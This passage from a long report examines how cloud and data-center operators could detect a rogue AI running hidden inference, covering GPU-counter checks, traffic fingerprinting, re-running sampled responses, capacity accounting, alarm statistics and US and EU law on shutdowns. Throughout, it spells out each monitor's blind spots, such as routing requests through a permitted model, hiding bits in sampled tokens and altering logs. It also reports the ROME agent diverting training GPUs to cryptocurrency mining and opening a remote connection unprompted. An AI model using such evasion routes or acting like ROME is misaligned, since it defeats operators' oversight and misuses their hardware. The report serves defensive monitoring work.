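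| 480 billion weights | 1 | 480 GB | 6 | 3 |
| 480 billion weights | 0.5 | 240 GB | 3 | 2 |
| 1 trillion weights | 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 6 |
| 1 trillion weights | 0.5 | 500 GB | 7 | 3 |

At 1 byte per weight, the 480-billion-weight model fits on one server with eight H100s and leaves 160 GB for the cache. If the cache took 0.33 MB per token, as in the earlier Llama example, 160 GB would hold about 480,000 tokens, enough for several agents with long histories. One copy of a large model therefore needs roughly one server, whose GPUs draw up to 5.6 kilowatts.

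In a data center with 100,000 GPUs, one such server is 0.008% of the total, or one server in 12,500. Across ten data centers of that size, the share is 0.0008%. A hundred copies would occupy less than 1% of one data center.

Running a copy of the model takes a much smaller share of a server's computing power than of its memory. With 35 billion weights in use, each token takes about 70 billion operations, so an agent writing 50 tokens a second needs less than 0.05% of the server's peak speed. Servers generate text well below peak speed, so the agent's share of actual output would be higher. In the earlier example of a server that processes 10,000 tokens a second, that share was 0.5%.

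A rogue AI may therefore not need its own copy of a model. If an operator has already loaded a suitable one for its customers, the AI can send requests to it, using a fraction of a percent of a server's capacity instead of a whole extra server.

### Four methods that don't look for training

| Method | Hidden inference it could reveal | Hidden inference it would miss | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
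| Checking a model's size from GPU counters | A model much larger or smaller than the declared one | Unauthorized use of the declared model | Three types of GPU |
| Recording outside traffic | Output that no declared job produced | Work whose results stay inside | Nothing yet |
| Re-running declared work | Responses from a substituted or altered model | Undeclared jobs, and a rogue AI's requests to a permitted model | Models with up to 30 billion weights |
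| Comparing verified work with total capacity | Computing that no declared job explains | Anything smaller than the measurement error | Energy use of one type of GPU |

Researchers designed most of these methods for inspectors who don't trust the operator. An operator searching its own machines can skip some of the precautions, but it is looking for something much smaller.

### Checking a model's size

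The monitoring system WAVE (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a GPU's detailed performance counters to test claims about the model the GPU is running. A model's width and number of layers determine the size of its matrix multiplications, so counts of calculations and of bytes loaded from memory limit which models could be running. The software searches for a model that fits the readings but contradicts the claim. For example, if an operator claims to be running a model with at least 70 billion weights, the claim stands if no smaller model fits the readings.

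The project's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests on versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models, using two consumer GPUs and an H100. The claimed size in these tests was 25% above or below the true one, so they give little evidence about smaller discrepancies. Another 14 cases test whether someone can make a model look smaller by dividing its calculations into pieces, but their layers are very small by current standards.

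WAVE's reported accuracy is 87–93%. If that accuracy held for the 10,000 permitted jobs in the example above, WAVE would mislabel between 700 and 1,300 of them. The method is more promising on a cluster that should be running only one model, where a model of another size would be suspicious, than on a public cloud, where customers run models of every size.

The slowdown of 13 to 54 times matters less if the operator profiles only a sample of requests. Even at 54 times, profiling one request in 10,000 would add about 0.5% to the total work. Access is a harder problem. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's profiling interface can monitor only programs that share a context with the profiler (roughly, those running as part of the same GPU program), and that operators often disable the counters for security. An operator could profile its own model service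 fairly easily, but probably not a tenant's.

New hardware could reduce the overhead of monitoring. Almusaddar and colleagues designed an on-chip monitor that slows programs by an average of 4.6%. They built it to detect attacks that corrupt a GPU program, so someone would have to adapt it to recognize models.

### Recording what enters and leaves

An AI has to send data out to affect the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a device that would let an inspector check a data center's outside traffic without reading it. The device converts everything that passes through it into hashes, short codes that change if the data changes but don't reveal the contents. The inspector keeps the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which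 checks whether the declared jobs produced it.

If a share f of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 0.1% of records are false, an inspector who checks 3,200 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If only one record in a million is false, the inspector needs about 3.2 million checks for the same chance. A single agent among a large cloud's customers would be closer to the second case. An operator can do better on its own network by searching the records of every connection. For example, it can look for GPU servers that send data out when they have no assigned job.

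The design assumes that someone guards the building, so that no unrecorded cable or radio link leads out of it. The device must also remove hidden signals from the timing of messages and the technical fields attached to them. Its designers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Recording outside traffic makes it harder to get results out, but it doesn't stop the hidden work. Recording seriously restricts an AI on a rented server, which can do little without contacting other machines. It matters less for an AI inside its developer's cluster. The company's code, research and other models may all be on the same internal network, so the AI could do a lot of damage without sending anything outside it.

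### Re-running samples of declared work

An operator can check that a response came from the declared model by running the model again. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software uses random numbers to pick one. These numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should produce nearly the same text.

In one common method, the software gives each possible token t a score and picks the highest:

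score(t) = ln p(t) + g(t)

Here p(t) is the token's probability and g(t) is a random number from the seed. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 1.1. The scores are −0.31 for "cat" and 0.18 for "dog", so the software should write "dog". If the response says "cat", the gap of 0.49 is probably too large to come from the small rounding differences between GPUs. One such token could be a fault, but a response full of them means something other than the declared process wrote it.

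Checking a response takes much less computing power than generating it, because the checker already has the finished text and can process all the tokens at once, as in prefill. This is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating them one at a time. Checking 1% of responses would take about 0.1–0.3% of the computing power the service used to generate all of them.

Rinberg and colleagues developed their version to catch an attacker who controls an inference server and hides stolen model weights in ordinary answers. They tested it on four open-weight models. With the largest, a 30-billion-weight model, the attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another,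 which in a million checks would mean up to 10,000 false alarms or about 100.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) limits false alarms with a series of fair bets, much as Kimpson and colleagues did with power readings, but bets on each response. In tests on four models, this quickly caught attackers who didn't know the seed. Some attackers who knew the seed went undetected for 250 responses by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, an agent writing 50 tokens a second could hide about 16 KB a day, which is too little to steal a large model but enough to send passwords or short instructions.

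These checks should be good at revealing a substituted model. Rinberg and colleagues cite a closely related test that could distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A rogue AI that replaced the model on a customer-facing server with its own would probably change the output far more than compression does.

Re-running can't detect a job that nobody declared, because there is no record to re-run. It also doesn't identify who sent a request. If a rogue AI sends its requests to a permitted model, every response is genuine and passes the check.

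The checker also needs the model, the prompts, the responses and the seeds. A company that serves its own model can record all of these and send them to a separate, well-protected machine for checking. A cloud provider whose tenants run their own models normally has none of them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that confidential computing is designed to prevent the provider from seeing them.

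### Comparing verified work with total capacity

Once an operator has confirmed that the declared work took place, it can subtract that work from what the hardware could have done:

unexplained capacity = total capacity − verified work − verified idle time

A large remainder suggests that something undeclared is using the machines. Of the four methods, only this one could find a hidden job without examining its output or knowing anything about the model.

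The difficulty is deciding how much capacity the declared work should have used. Suppose efficient software could do the work on 600 GPUs, but the operator says its less efficient software needed 800. An inspector would have to determine whether the extra 200 were wasted or used for something else. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the unsolved research problems. They also limit their proposals to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, which is more than a hundred times the size of a single copy of a model running on eight GPUs.

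A power meter could supply the total, but it can't confirm that the declared work ran. Kimpson and colleagues assume that it did when they calculate how much work an evader could hide. If nobody re-ran the declared work, a rogue AI that controlled the records could invent customer requests, skip them and use the computing time for its own work. Power draw would then be normal and the remainder would be zero.

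Even with re-running, power monitoring is too imprecise to reveal one copy in a large building. If Kimpson and colleagues' best-case limit of 5.9% applied to a data center with 100,000 GPUs, the unexplained remainder could hide 5,900 GPUs, enough for more than 700 copies. A rogue tenant could hide fewer, because it doesn't control the other customers' jobs. To notice a single copy, the operator would need an error below 0.008%.

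The comparison works much better on individual servers. A server with no assigned job should have almost nothing in its GPU memory and draw little power. If it holds 480 GB of data and draws several kilowatts, the operator can tell something is wrong without a classifier. Operators therefore have good reason to compare job assignments with power and memory readings regularly. But this won't find a copy on a server rented in the usual way, or an agent that adds 0.5% to a busy model's load.

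Systems that combine these methods are still at the design stage. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes one that inspectors could add to existing data centers. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and invites specialists to point out mistakes.

### How people noticed real cases

The clearest example of an AI agent misusing its developer's hardware is ROME, a model that Alibaba researchers were training to do programming tasks. *Let It Flow* reports that the first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

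The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred over several training runs, with no obvious pattern in their timing. The researchers compared the alert times with their own logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself, although its tasks neither requested nor required them. It had diverted GPUs from training to mining and, in one instance, opened a remote-access connection to an outside address.

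The firewall showed suspicious traffic, but identifying its cause required the agent's logs. An operator with only the firewall records might have blamed the traffic on a hacker, and one with only the agent's logs might never have searched them for evidence.

Hidden inference would have been harder to notice than mining or network probing. Mining produces recognizable traffic, and probing an internal network breaks security rules. A model that only generated text on the same GPUs would do neither until it tried to contact another system.

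The second case involves an agent built to run on hijacked AI models. The security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, the agent's operators sent the decoy their complete instructions, expecting a real model to follow them. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the agent had about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Its tasks included breaking into websites, stealing passwords and installing mining software, while the hijacked model's owner paid for the computing.

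The agent also had tools for finding more exposed models and leaked access keys. Symantec thought this pointed to "a design meant to sustain itself", according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. A rogue AI would also need to replace models as their owners cut off its access. But the decoy did not run the agent's tools, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) notes, and Symantec did not say how many break-ins succeeded. The case is good evidence that someone has built such an agent, but weak evidence of how well it works.

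Neither case shows an AI hiding its own inference. ROME's developers ran the model themselves, and the unauthorized work was mining. People operated the agent Symantec captured, and they exposed it by sending its instructions to a stranger.

Security companies call the unauthorized use of other people's models LLMjacking. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco found attackers apparently using companies' AI accounts instead of paying for their own computing. Sysdig (2026) describes an attacker who used an exposed model in June 2026 to direct an automated hacking tool. Sysdig also cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models.

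Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes one of these attacks, a conspicuously fast one from May 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. An attacker with a stolen access key tested the account's permissions, failed to get access to the provider's AI models and then obtained wider permissions. The account sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's rate limit slowed it down. Many of the requests appeared to come from the attacker's own customers. A rogue AI trying to stay hidden would have no reason to send so many requests, but it might still need to change permissions, and cloud access logs normally record those changes.

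### Who asked, who paid and where the output went

Unauthorized inference may look ordinary in GPU telemetry, which records the work itself. It is more likely to differ from permitted inference in who requested it, who is paying for it and which machines receive the output. The table lists what might look unusual in each situation.

| Where the AI runs | Identity and job records | Billing | Network |
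|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy on a rented server | A new account with weak proof of identity | One GPU server in use day and night | A download of hundreds of gigabytes, then little customer traffic |
| A hijacked cloud account | New permissions, or a login from an unfamiliar place | Charges for GPUs or models the customer has never used | Requests from unfamiliar addresses |
| An exposed model server | None, if the server requires no login | None, except the owner's costs for power and hardware | Requests from strangers |
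| Its developer's cluster | A job that no person remembers approving | GPU hours that belong to no project | Connections that the job doesn't need |

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, since many legitimate customers open new accounts and download large models. But an operator can follow up by asking the account holder about an unfamiliar job, which it can't do with only a power trace.

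Billing is most useful when the AI runs its own copy on a stolen account. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a server with eight GPUs costs $576 a day, or about $17,000 a month. A small business would notice that quickly, but a company that spends $1 million a month on computing might not, because its bill would rise by less than 2%.

An agent that uses a model its victim has already loaded costs the victim much less. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig says that an attacker using 2 billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike, while one who uses far fewer could "fly under the radar". An agent writing 50 tokens a second produces about 4.3 million a day, or 0.2% of Morin's figure. The account would also be charged for the text the agent reads, which can be many times what it writes, but one agent could still go unnoticed in a busy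 company's usage.

A limit on each access key would help more than a limit on the whole account. If a key belongs to one application that normally uses a million tokens a day, an extra 4.3 million is obvious, even if the whole company uses billions. Morin recommends limits on spending and activity. In the same article, Dan Moore of the identity-management company FusionAuth recommends keys that expire quickly and work only for the models their users need. A rogue AI would then have to keep obtaining new keys, and each attempt would give the operator another chance to notice it.

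When users don't log in or get billed, network records are the main evidence, but IP addresses alone are unreliable. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, and the day after the agent's instructions arrived, a related request came from a different address. The owner of an exposed server would do better to require a login than to try to identify each unauthorized user.

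Inside a developer's cluster, the most useful records link each job to the person or agent that started it. ROME's developers could trace the traffic to particular episodes because they had kept detailed logs of the agent's actions. GPUs don't keep a history that could replace these logs, and Monfared and colleagues point out that even the H100 has no built-in sealed record of its activity.

An AI that runs the management software might approve its own job, assign the hours to a real project and delete the connection log, so the operator should keep copies of these records on systems the AI can't change. In the ROME case, the alerts came from a cloud firewall rather than the training software, so the agent would probably have had to compromise a second system to suppress them.

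## Deciding what to do with an alarm

When hidden jobs are rare, most alarms are false, even from a good detector. Suppose a cloud runs 10,000 jobs, none of which should be training, but 10 are hidden training runs. The operator uses a classifier with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured for GPU counters, so it flags 98.9% of training jobs and 3.06% of all others. On average, it catches 9.9 of the 10 hidden jobs but also flags about 306 of the 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 3% of its alarms are correct.

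Accuracy does not reveal this problem, because the classifier still labels 96.9% of the jobs correctly. A detector that never raised an alarm would label 99.9% of them correctly without detecting anything.

Rahman and Tajdari also report that 97.4% of their classifier's alarms were right. That is true of their sample, in which more than half of the runs were training. To predict the figure for another mix of jobs, an operator can use

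odds that an alarm is right = (hidden jobs / innocent jobs) × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (10 / 9,990) × (98.9 / 3.06), or about 1 to 31. An alarm multiplies the odds by about 32, but they started at 1 to 999.

The classifier's probabilities need the same correction. Rahman and Tajdari weighted their examples so that training and non-training counted equally. On a cluster where half the jobs are training, a job that scores 90% therefore has a 90% chance of being training. Where only one job in 1,000 is training, the chance is about 0.9%. An operator who took the score literally would suspend more than a hundred innocent customers for every hidden job it stopped.

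The example treats the error rates as rates per job, but Rahman and Tajdari measured them on 30-second windows. An hour contains 120 separate windows, so an innocent job would get three or four false flags an hour on average. An operator therefore needs a rule for combining windows, such as the running total used with building power meters, and has to measure how often that rule flags whole jobs by mistake. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, given what could happen to a customer a provider wrongly reports to a regulator.

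### Adding a second check

The operator can run a second check on only the flagged jobs, so this check can be slower or more expensive than the first. It helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Their false alarms are independent if an innocent job that sets off the first check is no more likely than any other innocent job to set off the second.

The table assumes that both checks have the error rates above. In the third row, the second check also flags half of the innocent jobs that the first one flagged.

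| Rule for raising an alarm | Hidden jobs caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.9 | 306 | 3% |
| Both checks must flag the job, independent mistakes | 9.8 | 9 | 51% |
| Both checks must flag the job, shared mistakes | 9.8 | 153 | 6% |
| Either check may flag the job, independent mistakes | 10.0 | 602 | 2% |

Two checks that both measure power will probably make many of the same mistakes. A simulation that draws power in a training-like rhythm could set off both the GPU's counters and a probe on its cable because, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, a probe reads signals similar to those behind the counters. The probe still helps against forged readings, but it is less useful for identifying a harmless job that looks like training. Account history is a better second check for that. A customer who has run the same simulation every week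 for two years is unlikely to be a rogue AI, even if the power trace resembles training.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that monitoring at several levels forces an evader to defeat all of them at once. That holds only if an alarm from any one level is enough to start an investigation. This rule, shown in the last row, produces nearly twice as many false alarms. If an investigation requires alarms from every level, an evader needs to defeat only one. An operator could let any check trigger a quick review but require two different kinds of evidence before interrupting a job.

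### Routine monitoring and emergency searches

The right alarm threshold depends on what the operator will do next. Let p be the probability that a job is hidden, C the cost of acting against an innocent customer, and L the loss from leaving a hidden job alone. Acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a routine inquiry costs 1 unit, suspending an innocent customer costs 200, and leaving a hidden job alone costs 1,000. An inquiry is worthwhile if the probability of a hidden job is above 0.1%, and a suspension is worthwhile if it is above 17%. The single alarm in the example has a 3% chance of being right, which justifies an inquiry but not a suspension. Two independent alarms raise the probability to 51%, which justifies both.

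Staff time also limits routine monitoring. If each of the 316 alarms takes half an hour to review, one person would need about four weeks to review them all. An operator that gets this many alarms every day would have to raise the threshold or automate the first review.

In an emergency search for a known rogue AI, missing a job does far more harm. If L rises to 10,000 in the example, suspension becomes worthwhile at a probability of 2%. The operator should lower the threshold and accept what would normally be too many false alarms.

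The operator may also have leads that rule out most jobs. Suppose it knows that one rogue training job is running and can narrow the search to 200 jobs, perhaps by using download records. The same classifier would then raise about seven alarms, one of them right, compared with about 307 among the full 10,000 jobs. Spending a few hours narrowing the list may therefore help more than using a better classifier.

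A smaller list also makes a very low threshold practical. If the operator had to flag 20% of innocent jobs to catch a well-disguised one, a list of 200 would produce 40 false alarms, which staff could check by hand, while a list of 10,000 would produce 2,000.

The lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that a job is legitimate if the AI may be using a disguise. Against the worst disguise in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the classifier caught 43% of windows. If the same rate applied to whole jobs, passing the check would only lower a job's chance of being the rogue one from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 340. The operator shouldn't rule out jobs on that basis, especially since a rogue AI that only runs inference would pass every time.

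### A procedure for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues propose a procedure that combines classification with other evidence. The provider first lists the hardware configurations it offers that could efficiently train a frontier model. It records known jobs on each of them and uses the recordings to set and test its detection rules. For any customer who wants such hardware, or already has it, the provider then

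1. verifies the customer's identity,
2. asks what the customer intends to run,
3. tests this declaration with an automated classifier, and
4. follows up where useful, especially when the classifier is unsure.

The hardware list can eliminate most false alarms. If all 10 hidden jobs in the example were among 500 jobs on large clusters, the classifier would raise about 15 false alarms instead of 306, and 40% of its alarms would be right.

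An operator can start by asking the customer for an explanation, as a bank does about a strange transfer. For high-risk customers, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns the company. They think spot checks may be enough for less risky customers, with continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

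A search for a rogue AI needs a different shortlist, because one copy may need only a single server. The operator could start with GPU servers that have enough memory to run the model, then prioritize those with unusual account or network records. Declarations are less useful here, because a rogue AI can write a convincing one and the owner of a hijacked account made theirs honestly before the intrusion.

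Heim and colleagues also list penalties milder than closing an account, such as slowing a customer's access, reducing its computing power or stopping only the suspicious job. The table adapts this idea to an emergency.

| Response | Evidence that could justify it | Effect on an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|
| Save the records and run a second check | One alarm | None |
| Contact the account holder | One alarm | A few minutes of their time |
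| Block new rentals, permission changes and unfamiliar network connections | One alarm on a shortlisted job | Delays, and some jobs may fail |
| Pause the job and save its state | Two different kinds of evidence, or one if the account holder doesn't answer | Service stops, and recent work may be lost |
| Close the account | Confirmation from the account holder or an investigation | Loss of service until an appeal succeeds |
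| Shut down a cluster or region | Strong evidence that the AI is there and no way to isolate it | Everyone there loses service |

A message to a hijacked account could reach the AI, which might then move elsewhere, so the operator should contact the customer using details that predate the suspicious activity. If the operator can't be sure who will read the message, it may be safer to pause the job first and ask the customer about it afterward. The operator should also look for connected accounts before pausing anything, since stopping one copy of the AI could alert the others.

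### Who pays for a mistaken shutdown

A suspension harms the customer first. A training run that regularly saves its progress loses only the work done since the last save, plus the time spent waiting to resume. A hospital's booking system or a company's chatbot can't serve anyone until the suspension ends. This also harms the people who use it, even though they have no contract with the cloud provider.

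At the earlier price of $3 per GPU-hour, suspending 306 innocent customers with one eight-GPU server each would interrupt about $176,000 in rentals a day. The provider loses that income if it doesn't bill them for the suspended time. The customers' own losses could be much larger, and whether they can recover that money depends on their contracts.

Making the provider pay for its mistakes would encourage it to keep false alarms rare, but might also make it hesitate in a real emergency. A government that wants fast suspensions could offer to cover the cost of reasonable mistakes. Heim and colleagues say that a scheme for enforcing AI rules through compute providers should include a way to appeal and correct errors. An appeal that takes weeks would be little help to a small business whose account was suspended in an emergency, so the provider would need staff who can restore it within hours.

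An operator that can't separate its users may have to shut down all of them, as happened in 2026. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Claude Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, so it had to disable the models for everyone. Users in the UK lost access without warning. An operator that can trace a rogue AI only to a region would face the same problem on a larger scale, because stopping the AI would mean shutting down everyone in that region.

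### The case for monitoring, and the objections

Without monitoring by compute providers, governments depend largely on what AI developers report about themselves. Provider records are a separate source of evidence and can link a job to a person after an incident. Heim and colleagues compare the providers' role with the duties of airlines and banks, which already verify identities, keep records and sometimes refuse service. The case for monitoring is stronger for rogue AI, because no company will file a report on its behalf. Owners of hijacked accounts also benefit when a provider notices an intrusion they missed.

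Customers may object that monitoring invades their **privacy**. Rahman and Tajdari give the usual reply, that the telemetry is content-blind and doesn't expose training data or weights. But the MIT classifiers could recognize from content-blind readings which neural network a job was training. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some technical records could expose details of a customer's data. They want providers to state in their terms of service how they will collect, store and use such records. An operator could also delete the readings soon after the classifier processes them and let staff see only those from flagged jobs.

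The risk to **trade secrets** is greatest when the cloud provider also develops AI, because it could learn how many chips a rival uses, for how long and how efficiently, even without seeing any code. Heim and colleagues suggest rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and point out that other industries restrict how platform owners may compete on their own platforms. They also suggest that providers report to the government only cases they have reasonable grounds to suspect.

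Heim and colleagues answer the objection about the **burden on legitimate users** by limiting their scheme to the few companies able to train frontier models. They don't defend a broader US proposal to verify every foreign cloud customer, which a government advisory committee criticized as ineffective against cyber threats and harmful to privacy and competitiveness. The proposal would also burden smaller providers. Most of the companies behind i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a formal response to it, are small or medium-sized.

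A search for a rogue AI can't be limited to frontier developers, so it is better to make the first check automatic. In the 10,000-job example, about 97% of jobs would then pass without anyone contacting the customer.

Misuse by governments is the hardest objection to answer. Heim and colleagues cite a Chinese law that requires companies to help with intelligence work, and US orders in 2022 that gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They suggest confidential computing, since a provider can't hand over data it can't read. But confidential computing disables some of the counters that help detect hidden jobs. For customers in allied countries, they suggest that the provider report to the customer's own government instead of the US government.

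Content-blind telemetry doesn't help much against this kind of abuse either, because a government needs only a customer's name to order a provider to cut that customer off. Many businesses already worry about losing access to services, including 74% of respondents in a survey described in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Independent appeals and published counts of shutdown orders would address the danger more directly than better sensors.

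Most of these objections are weaker when a developer runs its own cluster, but the developer may not want to report what it finds. Heim and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and allowing direct inspections.

### What the law requires in Europe

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the companies that offer AI models, not on those that rent out the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, which gives the opinions of outside experts rather than the Commission's position.

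Erben and colleagues consider whether regulators could check these reports against cloud providers' records. They think this is technically feasible because providers already collect much of the data. Doing it legally is harder because around 75% of data centers are outside Europe. They therefore suggest letting developers ask their cloud providers for records to prove compliance, with providers free to refuse. This might help an honest developer but wouldn't uncover a rogue AI, which has no reason to ask.

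They also discuss identity checks on large cloud customers and a map of known computing clusters. They mention satellite images and energy tracking as ways to find undeclared clusters, but would use such intrusive methods only as a last resort, for high-risk actors suspected of persistent fraud. These are options for regulators, not existing duties under the Act.

### What the law requires in the United States

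In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed the rule that came closest to requiring a search for suspicious AI jobs. Cloud providers would have had to check customers' identities and report any transaction they knew could lead to a foreign customer training a large model useful for cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted.

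A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by renting the chips in another country (BIS, 2026). Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had until then generally treated renting out computing capacity as outside those controls.

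The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to the combined total at linked data centers, and the rule also covers centers that start serving such customers after they have the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that centers already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license.

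"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Suppliers must ask data centers about their customers, and if a data center won't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation. The rule also covers a customer that trains a model on behalf of a restricted company (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), so data centers need to know who their customers are working for.

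Operators don't generally need to know what each job is doing. One exception is computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online stores. This computing needs no license if the exporter reports it, so a data center relying on the exemption would have a reason to check that its customer isn't training a chatbot. None of the detectors in the earlier sections has been tested on that distinction.

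The rule is not very useful against a rogue AI. Its limit equals about 94 servers with eight H100s each, far more than one copy of the AI needs. An AI using an American company's account also wouldn't count as a restricted customer. The ownership checks could still help an operator find the right person to call after an alarm.

The rule may also change. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has legal authority for the whole rule. Congress has considered a bill to provide that authority but hasn't passed it.

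### Who can order a shutdown

Even after an operator finds a rogue AI, a government may be unable to order a quick shutdown. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. If companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts. Cutting the grid connection might not work anyway, because in two recent cases data centers that lost their connection kept running on backup power.

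Legislators in several countries have proposed emergency powers. Two US congressmen introduced a bill in July 2026 (Scroxton, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, 2026). An Australian member of parliament followed in September with a bill that would also pause construction of AI data centers, but it has no date for further debate (Cowra Guardian, *AI boom faces regional reality check*, 2026). The British government rejected a similar proposal that month, saying that blocking models in the UK wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

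For now, the fastest response is for the operator to suspend the job. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers add rules on AI to their terms of service, which they could enforce without waiting for a government order. A provider that wants the right to pause a suspicious job within minutes should put it in the contract before an emergency, along with the customer's right to a prompt review.
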